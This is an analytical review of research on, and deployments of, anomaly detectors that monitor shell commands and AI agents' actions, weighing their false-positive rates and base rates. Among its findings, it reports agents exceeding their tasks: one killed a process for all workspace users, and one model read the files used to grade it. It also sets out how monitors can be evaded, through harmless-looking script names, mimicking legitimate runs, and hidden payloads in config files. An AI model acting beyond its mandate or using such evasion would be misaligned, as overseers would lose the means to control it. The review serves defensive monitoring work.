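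Liu and Buford trained DistilBERT, a small language model, from scratch on the sessions by hiding parts of the text and having the model predict them. They then used the model to convert each session into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar sessions. Four standard outlier detectors measured how far each embedding was from the rest, and the average of their results was the session's anomaly score. This part of the method is unsupervised, meaning it needs no labels.

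Rare commands generally had higher scores. But a command's score was an average over all the sessions that contained it, so it also reflected whatever else happened in those sessions. For example, `alias` had a high score even though it only defines a shortcut. Longer sessions also tended to score higher, so an agent that works through a long task in one session could look anomalous just because the session was long.

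Liu and Buford don't measure how many high-scoring sessions were harmful, so the unsupervised score's precision and false-positive rate are unknown. They report that the outliers included significant cases that existing scripts had missed, but they don't say how many. They warn that a high score doesn't always indicate suspicious activity and suggest using the scores to decide which sessions experts should read first.

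Liu and Buford's examples show how many sessions a reviewer might have to read. In one session, which they call potential exfiltration, someone started a temporary web server in a folder of database backups and downloaded a file from it. The session scored 1.89 standard deviations above the mean. The scores were close to a normal distribution, so about 3% of sessions would score higher, or roughly 34,000 over the 90 days. Another session scored 3.13, but its main actions were wiping a disk before an installation and changing start-up settings, which can both be ordinary maintenance.

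Liu and Buford also trained a supervised classifier, which learns from labelled examples. They labelled sessions by counting keywords that attackers often use. A session with at least three different keywords counted as abnormal, and a session with none counted as normal. They left out the 335,322 sessions with one or two different keywords, which were 29% of the total. The test set had 2,842 abnormal sessions and 79,036 normal ones, so the base rate of abnormal sessions was 3.5%.

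The best classifier learned from 2,048 examples of each class. It found 98.9% of the abnormal sessions with a precision of 79%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 0.9%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.88. With 16 examples of each class, the F1 score was 0.26.

These figures measure how well the classifier learned the keyword rule, not how well it detects attacks. A program that counted the keywords would get a perfect score. The keywords include `ping`, `kill`, `chmod`, `curl` and `sudo`, which developers and administrators use all the time. A coding agent could easily use three of them while installing and testing a web server, so the classifier would probably flag many harmless agent sessions.

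### Rarity across a data centre

Scoring every command with a language model also takes a lot of computing power. In *SCADE*, Vinay and Mangal (2024) of Microsoft raise this concern about such methods, including that of Lin et al., who adapted a language model to command lines by training it to reconstruct or classify them. *SCADE* uses simpler statistics instead.

SCADE scores each process start on Windows separately. It combines the command with details such as the user and parent process, and splits the result into single terms and pairs of terms. One of its two scores comes from BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents. BM25 gives more weight to terms that occur in fewer records, as a rarity score based on probability does. The pairs can reveal unusual combinations, such as a familiar program with a familiar option that nobody has used with it before.

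An event passes this stage if either score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores were normally distributed, one such threshold would let through about 67,000 of every million events. SCADE then checks the remaining events against five days of activity by the same user and machine. It treats a command as benign if it is rare across the data centre but common on that machine.

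Vinay and Mangal tested SCADE on real data from a Microsoft data centre while colleagues simulated attacks on test machines. They report a signal-to-noise ratio of 100% for this test, and elsewhere report that both the ratio and the true-positive rate were above 98%. But they don't define the ratio or give the number of attacks, flags or legitimate events. The 100% might mean that every flag was correct or that SCADE found every attack, and neither reading gives a false-positive rate or a base rate.

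SCADE was also deployed in an environment with 18 million machines. The most specific discovery reported there was two test processes left running for over a year, which were useful to find but weren't an attack.

The check against local history could help with agents that do the same work on the same machine every day, but it would help less with an agent that runs in a new container for each task and so has no history there. Like a first-use rule, it could also miss a repeated attack.

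### Anomalies as examples of harmless commands

Gelman and Bergeron (2025), of the security company Sophos, used anomaly detection to find unusual but harmless commands and trained a separate classifier on them. In *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, they argue that using anomaly detection to find malicious commands directly causes too many false positives to be practical.

The reasoning is that companies usually collect benign training examples from frequent, simple commands, because those are easy to label in large numbers. The training data then contains few complicated commands that are harmless. As a result, the classifier may label a harmless command, such as a long administrative script, as an attack because it is complicated.

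Gelman and Bergeron collected data throughout January 2025. One version of their method used all the company's telemetry, about 50 million unique command lines a day, and described each one with features such as its randomness and its use of special characters. Another version, which needed fewer resources, used a daily sample of 4 million and embeddings from an existing language model. In both versions, three outlier detectors selected anomalies, and a filter removed near-duplicates. OpenAI's language model o3-mini then labelled each remaining command as benign or malicious.

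Analysts checked a full week of these labels and found almost 100% of the "benign" labels correct. The article doesn't give the share of anomalies that were malicious, so it is unclear how much the language model contributed. If 999 of every 1,000 anomalies were benign, a program that labelled everything benign would be right 99.9% of the time.

The researchers added the benign anomalies to two training sets, one labeled using fixed text patterns and another that also drew on customer investigations, other customer data and programs run in an isolated test environment. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier gives a random malicious command a higher score than a random benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

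| Training data | AUC, commands labelled by experts | AUC, following three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Several sources | 0.6138 | 0.9979 |
| Several sources and anomalies from all data | 0.8935 | 0.9990 |
| Several sources and anomalies from the sample | 0.8063 | 0.9988 |
| Text patterns | 0.7072 | 0.9988 |
| Text patterns and anomalies from all data | 0.7689 | 0.9990 |
| Text patterns and anomalies from the sample | 0.7077 | 0.9995 |

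The expert labels came largely from incident investigations. On the test that used these labels, the extra examples improved the classifier trained on several sources by 28 points, but anomalies from the smaller sample hardly changed the classifier trained on text patterns.

The same classifier scored 0.9979 on the following three weeks but only 0.6138 on the commands labelled by experts. Someone who ran only the easier test would have concluded that the classifier was nearly perfect and that the extra examples made no real difference.

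Gelman and Bergeron write that the method significantly reduced false positives, but they don't publish the false-positive rate from before or after applying it. AUC can't replace that rate because it covers all thresholds, while a team with 50 million command lines a day can use only a very strict threshold. They also don't give the base rate in either test or measure how badly anomaly detection performed by itself.

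The method should be fairly easy to adapt to agents, which produce many unusual but harmless commands. Labeling commands correctly would be harder, though, because the command line doesn't contain the user's request.

### Language models that read security logs

Two studies from 2026 had language models judge the activity itself. Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, compared three models with two widely used monitoring systems: Wazuh, which applies fixed rules, and OpenSearch, which looks for statistical anomalies. The 75 test scenarios involved logins, not shell commands. The researchers generated them in a laboratory and labelled each by severity.

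The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, missed 11.8% of the anomalous scenarios, while Wazuh missed 68.6% and OpenSearch 74.5%. The published percentages imply that 51 of the 75 scenarios (68%) were anomalous. Llama wrongly flagged 2 of the 24 normal scenarios, Wazuh 1, and OpenSearch none.

The test contains so many anomalies that it favors detectors that flag readily. One that flagged everything would be right 68% of the time, while Wazuh was right 52% of the time. A false-positive rate of 2 in 24, or 8%, would be far too high for alerts about everyday activity. The models also received a written description of each scenario and a list of cues to consider, which a live system would have to produce from raw logs.

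Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five models on operating-system logs, which are closer to the kernel records an agent leaves. Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios from Linux and Windows machines. They created 25 by carrying out known attack techniques or harmless tasks on virtual machines, and took the other 26 from a public dataset, whose attack labels they checked by hand.

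In the exfiltration task, a model had to identify the stolen file and the time it left the machine. The logs listed which process did what to which file or network address, and the model read 400 lines at a time. These are the combined results for seven exfiltration scenarios and 15 harmless ones:

| Model | Attacks found, of 7 | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 | 3 | 70% |
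| GPT-5 mini | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 18 | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 37 | 16% |

The models did better on exfiltration than on the other tasks, and GPT-5 did very well. But seven attacks are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, and a model that found all seven could still miss about a third of all such attacks. All five models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

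The false-positive rates depend heavily on the unit. Anand and colleagues divide by the number of log lines, about 76,000 in these scenarios, so GPT-5's three false positives give a rate of 0.004%. But the scenarios cover less than two hours of activity in total. If a machine were this busy all day, GPT-5 would produce almost 40 false positives a day at the same rate.

The researchers also revised their instructions to the models after looking at false positives from some of the test scenarios. The new instructions described typical exfiltration methods and excluded temporary files from the definition of sensitive data. GPT-5 mini's F1 score for detecting exfiltration rose from 0.12 to 0.62. Part of this gain may not carry over to new logs, because the researchers had seen the correct answers for some of the test scenarios.

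When models only had to decide whether activity was malicious, some flagged almost everything. In the public dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of 145 harmless sections of log, and GPT-5 flagged 12. Llama 4 Maverick flagged 24, although it had made no errors on the researchers' own scenarios. The benchmark assumes that an alert has already pointed the analyst to a few seconds or minutes of activity, so it tests whether a model can review alerts, not whether it can monitor an agent continuously.

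Different models rarely made the same mistake, so Anand and colleagues suggest that combining several could reduce false positives. They examined the 19 mistakes that at least four models shared. In 18 of them, the models' explanations relied on the names of files, scripts or scheduled tasks. One harmless task looked like an attack because it was named `clear_logs`. An attacker can exploit this reliance on names by giving a malicious script a harmless one, such as `sync_cache.sh`.

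## Experiments on the recorded actions of AI agents

There are fewer experiments on agents than on people. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 on agent security. Only 3.5%, or about three, concerned the security of running code. TraceAegis, OpenClawBench and AgentSpy provide some newer evidence. All three recorded agents at work and tried to separate normal runs from abnormal ones, but each defined "abnormal" differently.

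### Rules learned from normal runs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns from an agent's normal work. It reads the tool calls that pass through a gateway between the agent and its tools, including each call's input, output and position in the sequence. It doesn't need the prompts or the model's reasoning, which a company may be unable to log.

One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It uses one tool to fetch a list of valid symptoms, uses another to find suitable departments, and then gets a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact either one first. A detector that compared whole sequences of actions would treat the two orders as different behaviour.

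TraceAegis avoids this problem by assigning each tool a level. The level starts as the tool's earliest position in any normal run. An algorithm then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all runs, which puts tools that can occur in either order on the same level. The symptom list ends up on level 1, the recommendation tool on level 2 and the 18 departments on level 3. TraceAegis then splits each run into units such as "symptom list, recommendation, orthopaedics". There are 306 ways (18 × 17) to visit two departments, but 18 units cover them all, so the detector needs far fewer examples.

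A language model then writes rules for the units. If one patient went to orthopaedics with knee pain and another with arm pain, the combined rule accepts either symptom. The model keeps conditions that appear in most examples and drops outliers.

The detector checks a new run in two steps:

1. It splits the run into units and looks up whether each has occurred before. If any unit is new, it flags the run.
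2. If every unit is familiar, a language model compares the details with the rules. The wording can differ, so "chest discomfort" matches "chest pain". If a condition has no match, the detector flags the run.

The other test agent handles purchase requests for a simulated car manufacturer. For each agent, the researchers generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. Half of the abnormal runs had new sequences of actions, caused by malicious tool responses or by requests outside the agent's purpose, such as a search for sensitive files. The other half had familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

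Liu and colleagues don't publish a false-positive rate. But their percentages fit a test set of 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs, which implies these rates:

| Language model in TraceAegis | Clinic: detected | Clinic: false positives | Purchasing: detected | Purchasing: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 8% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97% | 9% | 93% | 12% |
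| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 16% | 86% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |

The clinic's false-positive rate varies by a factor of about ten depending on the language model. The learned rules improve detection but sometimes also raise the false-positive rate. With DeepSeek-V3, they increased the share of abnormal purchasing runs detected from 76% to 93% and the false-positive rate from 4% to 7%.

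In the purchasing test, TraceAegis found all 150 new sequences with every model, but at most 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content.

The researchers also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, where an internal team attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, a hidden payload in a public repository's configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 manipulated sequences. The researchers call this 94.3% accuracy, but it is only a detection rate, because they don't report how many normal runs TraceAegis flagged.

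All of these agents follow a mostly fixed workflow, which suits the method. As with new-tool rules, the first check would find nothing in a coding agent that does everything through one shell tool. Using program names instead would help only a little. Coding agents go back and forth between reading, editing and testing, so most programs would probably end up on the same level.

### Labels for faulty work

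*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 31,264 runs of the agent software OpenClaw with six language models. The tasks came from an existing benchmark of tool use that checks the final result automatically. Of 43,750 steps inventoried from these runs, 7% ran shell commands or other code.

To label the runs, the researchers converted each one into steps, each containing the model's reasoning, its action and the result. A program calculated a risk score from features such as errors and writes to external files, but this score only guided the labelling. A language model then decided in separate stages whether a run needed closer examination, what kind of anomaly it contained, where the anomaly began and whether the label was consistent. For the training and test data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled the runs again, and the researchers kept only its high-confidence labels.

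Of the 31,135 runs that passed the benchmark's own check, 9.3% still received an anomaly label. The test set of 2,646 runs contains 391 anomalies of five kinds:

| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Committed to a result despite signs that it lacked the ability or tools | 202 |
| Wrote or committed to something before resolving an important ambiguity | 134 |
| Made a strong commitment on weak evidence | 33 |
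| Changed an external file before checking enough | 12 |
| Ignored an error and took riskier steps | 10 |

All five are kinds of faulty work. The labels have no category for attacks, so none of the 391 anomalies is labeled as a security problem. A hasty write could destroy or expose data, but the labels don't separate such writes from harmless ones.

The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 12B, to recognise the anomalies and compared it with two untrained models:

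| Detector | Anomalies detected | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, trained | 81% | 7% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 81% | 35% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B, untrained | 81% | 44% | 24% |

All three detected the same share of anomalies, so training helped only by reducing false positives. The 66% may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers also used the test set to choose the training schedule.

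Two people then labelled 300 of the test runs without seeing the automatic labels. Their final labels marked 25 runs as anomalous, while the automatic labels marked the same 25 and 20 more. Judged by the human labels, the trained detector's precision fell to 45%. Most of this drop comes from the smaller share of anomalous runs, which would have lowered precision to about 50% even if the detector's error rates had not changed. The two people also disagreed on 22 runs, almost as many as the 25 they finally labelled anomalous. Faulty work is evidently hard to define, which limits how reliable a detector can be, since it can't be much more reliable than its labels.

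Written definitions of the five kinds of anomaly also reduced false positives, without any training. They raised GPT-5.4's precision on the human-labelled runs from 17% to 41%. With the same definitions, another untrained model, MiniMax-M3, found all 25 anomalies with a precision of 54%, which was better than the trained detector. This comparison is uncertain because there were only 25 anomalies.

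### How much legitimate runs differ

A learned baseline works only if an agent's normal runs resemble each other. Bühler and colleagues measured this resemblance with AgentSpy. They kept only the system calls that started a program, opened a file or connected to a host. They ignored process numbers, which change from run to run, and combined the activity of the agent and all its child processes. They represented each run as three lists of counts, for commands, files and hosts.

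They converted each count to a share of its list and compared two runs with this formula:

similarity = sum of the smaller shares / sum of the larger shares

Suppose one run makes all its connections to Crossref, and another makes half to Crossref and half to Bing. The smaller of the two runs' shares is 0.5 for Crossref and 0 for Bing, and the larger is 1 for Crossref and 0.5 for Bing. The similarity is the sum of the smaller shares divided by the sum of the larger ones, or 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33. It ranges from 0 for runs with nothing in common to 1 for runs with identical shares. The overall similarity is the average for the three lists.

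The researchers used Codex to run 77 tasks three times with each of three models. With GPT-5.6 Terra, runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60. The average fell to 0.30 when the researchers replaced one or two of the three runs with runs of a very different task. Across all three models, runs in the unmixed sets were more similar to each other than runs in the mixed sets in 92.2% of comparisons.

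So the method can usually distinguish one task from another. But 0.60 is far from 1, even though the model, task and starting environment were the same each time. In the citation task, for example, three successful runs started 32, 57 and 109 programs. Running times also varied in a separate test with ten runs of each task, with a standard deviation between 7% and 85% of the median.

This variation can hide an attack. Suppose a hijacked agent repeats the first citation run exactly but also steals a key, which adds two commands, two file accesses and one connection. Its similarity to the first run would be 0.91, compared with only 0.72 for the second legitimate run. Any threshold low enough to accept the second legitimate run would also accept the hijacked one.

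The researchers used similarity only to study reliability, and relied on fixed rules to detect attacks. The rules cover reading secrets, changing or deleting files outside the workspace, gaining privileges or running programs from untrusted places, and connecting to hosts that aren't on an allow list. One forbidden system call triggers an alert, however normal the rest of the run is.

The repeated runs also help to judge the rule for hosts. In 46 of the 77 tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra never contacted a host other than the model provider, so any other connection would be a clear warning sign. In the remaining 31 tasks (40%), at least one run contacted another host, so the rule would have produced an alert in each of them if the allow list contained only the model provider. The rule produced no alerts in the 32 clean runs of the security test, but that result may not hold for tasks that use the internet.

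Bühler and colleagues recommend extending the allow list for each task. This is practical if someone knows the necessary hosts in advance. But a list based on the agent's instructions would have caused a false alert in the citation run where the agent turned to Bing and DuckDuckGo.

### After a new model or prompt

A baseline can also become outdated when a company changes the agent's model or standing instructions. None of the three studies tested the same agent before and after such a change, but two compared models in the same harness.

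In Codex, the median task took 103 seconds with GPT-5.6 Terra and 413 seconds with GLM-5.3 Flash. If both models issued the same number of commands, an agent switched from GLM to GPT would issue commands about four times as fast while working. That would trigger a burst rule like NabaOS's, which fires above three times the average.

Bühler and colleagues also found activity unrelated to the task in 2 of the 40 tasks that GPT-5.6 Terra passed every time (5%), compared with 11 of 27 for DeepSeek V4 Flash (41%). DeepSeek was also the only model that read the files used to grade it. The models passed different sets of tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a team that switches from GPT to DeepSeek can expect many accesses that its old baseline doesn't contain.

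The six models in *OpenClawBench* also differed, with the share of anomalous runs in the test set ranging from 8% for GLM-4.5-Air to 20% for DeepSeek-R1. A detector trained on labelled anomalies seems to work fairly well despite such differences. When the researchers trained a version without any runs from GPT-OSS-20B and tested it on that model, its F1 score was 0.77, compared with 0.79 for the version trained on all six. But both versions were trained to recognise faulty work rather than departures from one agent's normal behaviour, so the result provides little evidence about learned baselines.

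After a model change, TraceAegis still accepts as normal the sequences that only the previous model used, because new runs can add relationships between tools to its hierarchy but never remove old ones. A team could rebuild the profile from scratch after each change, but the detector would have little history at first.

There is even less evidence about prompt changes. The AgentSpy security test varied only the malicious instruction, so it doesn't show how legitimate changes to an agent's instructions affect its behaviour.

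### Which of the four signals the studies tested

None of the three studies tested off-hours execution or command bursts, and only AgentSpy tested anything close to an exfiltration signature.

| Signal | TraceAegis | OpenClawBench | AgentSpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-hours execution | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Command bursts | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Unusual commands | New sequences of tools, not shell commands | Not tested separately | Differences between legitimate runs, with no threshold |
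| Exfiltration signatures | Not tested separately | Not tested | Rules for secret files and unlisted hosts |

Off-hours execution would be hard to test with laboratory runs of this kind, because the researchers decide when each run starts, so the hour reflects their schedule rather than the agent's or an attacker's. A proper test needs records from agents in everyday use.

Burst signals would be easier to test, since AgentSpy's log contains a timestamp for every system call. But AgentSpy's similarity measure uses only each activity's share, so it would miss any burst that didn't change the mix of activities. For example, a run that did everything twice as often would have a similarity of 1 to the original.

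Neither *TraceAegis* nor *AgentSpy* measured how well the rarity of a single shell command indicates an attack. The closest result is TraceAegis's detection of new tool sequences, but the study doesn't separate the false positives of the sequence check from those of the content check.

The evidence for exfiltration signatures is positive but very limited. AgentSpy detected every run in which the agent carried out the exfiltration attack, but there were at most five such runs, all with the same attack. The results also don't show whether the rule for secrets or the rule for hosts would have been enough by itself.

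### Too many attacks in the test sets

Half of the runs in the apparent TraceAegis test set were abnormal, and 36% of the runs in the AgentSpy security test were harmful. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, with the same error rates, precision would be far lower:

| Test | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 97% | 2.8% |
| TraceAegis, purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 93% | 1.3% |
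| AgentSpy | 100% | Between 0.9% and 100% |

The range for AgentSpy is so wide because 32 clean runs can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 9%.

The base rate in *OpenClawBench* may be more realistic for its own purpose, because faulty work is much more common than attacks. But its trained detector flags 18% of runs, which would be about 1,800 flags a day at a company with 10,000 daily agent sessions. Almost all of them would be irrelevant to a security team looking for attacks.

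A convincing test needs far more legitimate runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 legitimate runs without a false positive. That seems feasible. The reliability experiments by Bühler and colleagues included 693 runs, which took 65 hours and about 2 billion tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). At the same rate, 3,000 runs would take about 280 hours and 9 billion tokens.

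## What deployed detectors and surveys report

A deployed detector can process 3,000 legitimate runs quickly. The data company Snowflake checks about 18,000 agent runs a day. But outside a laboratory nobody plants the attacks, so companies don't know in advance which runs are harmful. They therefore tend to publish how much they flag, and only occasionally how many of the flags were correct.

### Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions

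Snowflake gives the most detailed account, in a post about its own internal agents. Its detector reads the whole record of a session, including messages, tool calls, results and timestamps, after software has removed sensitive data. A triage stage selects suspicious items, and a separate adjudication stage judges them. The detector processes long sessions in overlapping parts and combines the findings into one result per session.

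Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from a snapshot of the company's data. They compared the original request, the agent's actions, any evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

| Reviewers' verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

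Precision was therefore 3.4% counting only the confirmed cases, and would be at most 8.0% if all 28 open cases turned out to be harmful. Because harmful sessions are rare, the base-rate calculation predicts low precision even for a good detector.

Most of the false positives came from work that uses the same techniques as an attack, such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. Snowflake concluded that neither the technique nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context. The confirmed cases included both blocked attempts and actions that took effect. In some of them, agents had apparently gone beyond what they were asked to do, although Snowflake had designed the detector to find misuse by users.

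The review can't provide a false-negative rate because it covered only 610 flagged sessions, which exclude any harmful sessions the detector missed. The review would have produced the same results whether the detector missed 7 of 28 harmful sessions (25%) or 189 of 210 (90%).

The false-positive rate is unknown too, since Snowflake doesn't give the total number of sessions in the snapshot. The 561 wrong flags would be 5.6% of 10,000 legitimate sessions but 0.06% of a million. Snowflake warns that the results don't measure accuracy in production.

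The same post mentions 98.2% accuracy for fast decision models in a passage about future work, but doesn't describe a test. Accuracy is also a poor measure when so few sessions are harmful.

Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would give limited information about misses. If 3,000 sampled sessions contained no harmful ones, the true share could still be as high as about 0.1%. Among 100,000 unflagged sessions, that would mean up to about 100 missed cases, almost five times as many as the reviewers confirmed. Planting known attacks is more efficient, but the resulting miss rate applies only to similar attacks.

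### What authorisation adds

In a later post, Snowflake describes a version of the detector that uses more context. A small, cheap model screens every run, and a more capable model then assesses the suspicious ones using additional information, such as the user's role and permissions.

Snowflake tried this version for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions from staff who test its security by attacking it. At first the detector found potentially risky activity by each of these users. Once it took their authorised scope into account, it issued no alerts.

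This is good evidence that context can remove false positives. It is weaker evidence that the remaining detector works, because Snowflake doesn't report whether any tester went beyond the authorised scope. If none did, zero alerts was the correct result, and the trial didn't test whether the detector would catch a violation. Using authorisation this way also creates a risk, because an attacker who hijacks a tester's agent would inherit the tester's permission to run attacks, at least within the same scope.

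A second trial used about 12,000 runs by engineering staff as a control group. The detector flagged three people. In one case, an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace, which Snowflake confirmed was a rogue action. The other two people were doing software development that resembled network enumeration (searching a network for machines and services). One correct flag in three is much better than 3.4%, but it is a share of people rather than sessions, and the groups of staff may also have differed.

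Snowflake also checked for misses more directly in this evaluation by having three language models independently review every run, including those the detector had judged benign. People then examined the runs on which the models disagreed. This could reveal some misses, but Snowflake doesn't publish how many it found. A harmful run that all three models considered harmless would not have reached a person. Such shared mistakes occurred in the tests by Anand and colleagues, but rarely.

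In production, the detector flags less than 0.2% of the 18,000 daily runs, or fewer than 36 a day. One or two people could probably review that many. Snowflake does not report the precision of these flags.

### Google's statistical first pass

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection also runs a low-compute stage before a high-compute one, but its first stage relies more on statistics. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, simple statistical and machine-learning models search the logs for outliers. A language model then examines the unusual sessions and explains its verdict. A third layer can inspect individual tool calls and their parameters.

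Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives an example of how the layers divide the work. A company has an inventory agent with a tool for listing items. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule.

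The first layer flags the session for the number and repetition of its calls. If the catalogue had 20,000 items, the agent would need 200 calls, which would also exceed KavachOS's limit of 100 an hour. But a count of 200 could equally come from a loop, a retry problem or a large legitimate task. The second layer analyses the exchange, identifies each call as a request for the next batch, and classifies the session as systematic copying of the catalogue. It reports resource exhaustion with "Critical" severity and a probability of 95%, and recommends measures such as rate limiting.

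With the conversation, a reviewer can go from an unexplained volume signal to a specific claim about what the agent was doing. The conversation may not show whether the user was allowed to do it, because an employee checking the stock before an annual audit might make the same request and cause the same calls. Snowflake's trials suggest that knowing the user's role would settle such a case.

If the 95% is a well-calibrated probability, about 19 of every 20 findings with this score should be correct. Google publishes no check of this and no false-positive or false-negative rates, and the catalogue case is an illustration rather than a measured result.

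Two-stage detectors reduce false positives at the price of some additional misses. Take 10,000 sessions, of which 10 are harmful, and assume these invented rates:

| | Harmful sessions flagged | Legitimate sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone (detects 80%, wrongly flags 2%) | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| Both stages (the second keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones) | 7.2 | 10 | 42% |

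The second stage improves precision about tenfold, but it can't recover the two harmful sessions that the first stage missed. A first pass based on volume could discard attacks that look statistically ordinary before a language model reads them. For example, the single script that stole SSH keys in the AgentSpy test would not stand out by its number of tool calls.

Google's analysis runs separately from the agent, so it does not slow the agent down, but a finding can arrive after the harm has occurred. An application can retrieve the findings and block later tool calls or stop a later turn. In the catalogue example, the user may already have much of the data by then.

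### 1.8 million prompts and fewer than 30 alerts

Salesforce reports the largest volume of agent activity. In *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a security conference talk, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) described a detector for Agentforce, the platform on which Salesforce's customers build their own agents. The detector processes about 1.8 million prompts a day and raises fewer than 30 alerts, without reading the text of the prompts, which belongs to the customers.

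According to notes based on the transcript of *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, the detector measures how often an agent queries the database in a session, what share of the data it retrieves, and how rarely agents use the fields it reads. It compares these measures with baselines for the user, the agent and the customer's organisation. The agent baseline was particularly useful because an agent built for one purpose behaves more predictably than a person.

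The team also tried scoring the complexity of each query, expecting attackers to write complicated queries. This failed because the agents write the queries, so complexity mostly reflected the agent's design. A detector that treats long or complicated shell commands as suspicious could have the same problem.

Fewer than 30 alerts for 1.8 million prompts is less than one alert per 60,000 prompts. Even if every alert were wrong, the false-positive rate per prompt would be below 0.002%. The rate per session is higher, because the detector scores sessions and one session can contain many prompts.

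The alert count doesn't measure how much abuse the detector misses. Raising a detector's threshold reduces its alerts, and the speakers recommended adjusting detection to produce the desired number, so the figure may partly reflect how many alerts the team wanted to investigate. According to the notes, there were 55,000 monitored organisations, so at 30 alerts a day the average organisation would have one alert about every five years. That rate could mean that abuse is rare or that the detector misses most of it.

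The number of correct alerts is also missing. At the time of the talk, the team was still building a process for recording whether each alert was correct. It also planned an exercise in which an internal team would attack agents in a controlled environment, which would provide a detection rate for those attacks. The notes contain no results from the exercise.

The team expects many false alerts during an agent's first 14 days, much longer than NabaOS's 24-hour learning period. The version in the talk worked in daily batches, so it detected anomalies 12 to 24 hours after they occurred. A related talk, Machine Learning Week's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2026), describes a proof of concept that groups agents by more than 30 features, including query keywords, IP addresses and content filter warnings.

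### Detectors that read shell commands

None of the published results separate shell commands from the many other things agents do on these platforms. All three companies also have a commercial reason to present their detectors favourably.

| Detector | Activity it reads | Shell commands | Company's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | Messages, tool calls and their results | Presumably, as one type of tool call | Plans to offer the detector to customers |
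| Google Cloud, Agent Anomaly Detection | Prompts, responses, tool calls and execution traces | Presumably, if the agent has a shell tool | Sells the platform and is testing the detector with selected customers |
| Rittinghouse and Huang | Database access and other actions on Agentforce | None described | Salesforce sells Agentforce |

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a separate product that watches the processes, scripts and libraries in an agent's environment. It has rules to detect remote file-copy tools, shells started by an unexpected parent process, and commands that search for private keys. It also uses language processing to recognise malicious Bash and Python scripts. Several of these rules are exfiltration signatures or checks for unusual commands.

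According to the documentation, which includes no error rates, the watching program can take up to a minute to start, so it may miss an agent's first commands, or all the commands of a very short-lived agent. The product also stores only the data that it classifies as part of an incident. A team would therefore need a separate audit log to find attacks that the detector missed, or to estimate its false-negative rate by sampling the events it ignored.

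### What security teams believe about their baselines

Surveys cover many more companies, but they collect opinions about detectors rather than test results. The most relevant is Abnormal AI's *2026 State of Behavioral Security Report*, published in November 2026. Abnormal AI surveyed 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining 'normal' agent behavior*.

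Abnormal AI has a direct interest in the survey's findings because it sells behavioural baselines for users, applications and agents. Its product page lists email, sign-in permissions, identity and browser activity as the data behind these baselines, but not shell commands. The survey's questions were about agents in general, so its results may not apply to agents that mainly work in a shell.

In Abnormal's summary, 46% of respondents rated themselves "not at all effective" at establishing what is normal for AI agents. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior while they're still defining normal* reports that about two in five considered their organisations very or extremely effective, which leaves about one in seven in between. IT Brew separately reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining a baseline.

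Some of this split could reflect real differences between agents, since some do much more varied work than others. But other answers are a reason to treat the self-ratings with caution. About 72% of respondents thought their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by non-human accounts than by people. Yet only about half had baselines for AI agents and about half for service accounts, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. And 87% said behavioural baselining was mostly or fully in operation, although almost half rated it as ineffective for agents.

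Respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to using baselines more widely. This fits Snowflake's review, in which 92% of flags concerned authorised work. But the survey counted how many people complained about false positives and did not measure the false-positive rate. A team may complain because its detector is inaccurate or because it has too few people to read a reasonable number of alerts.

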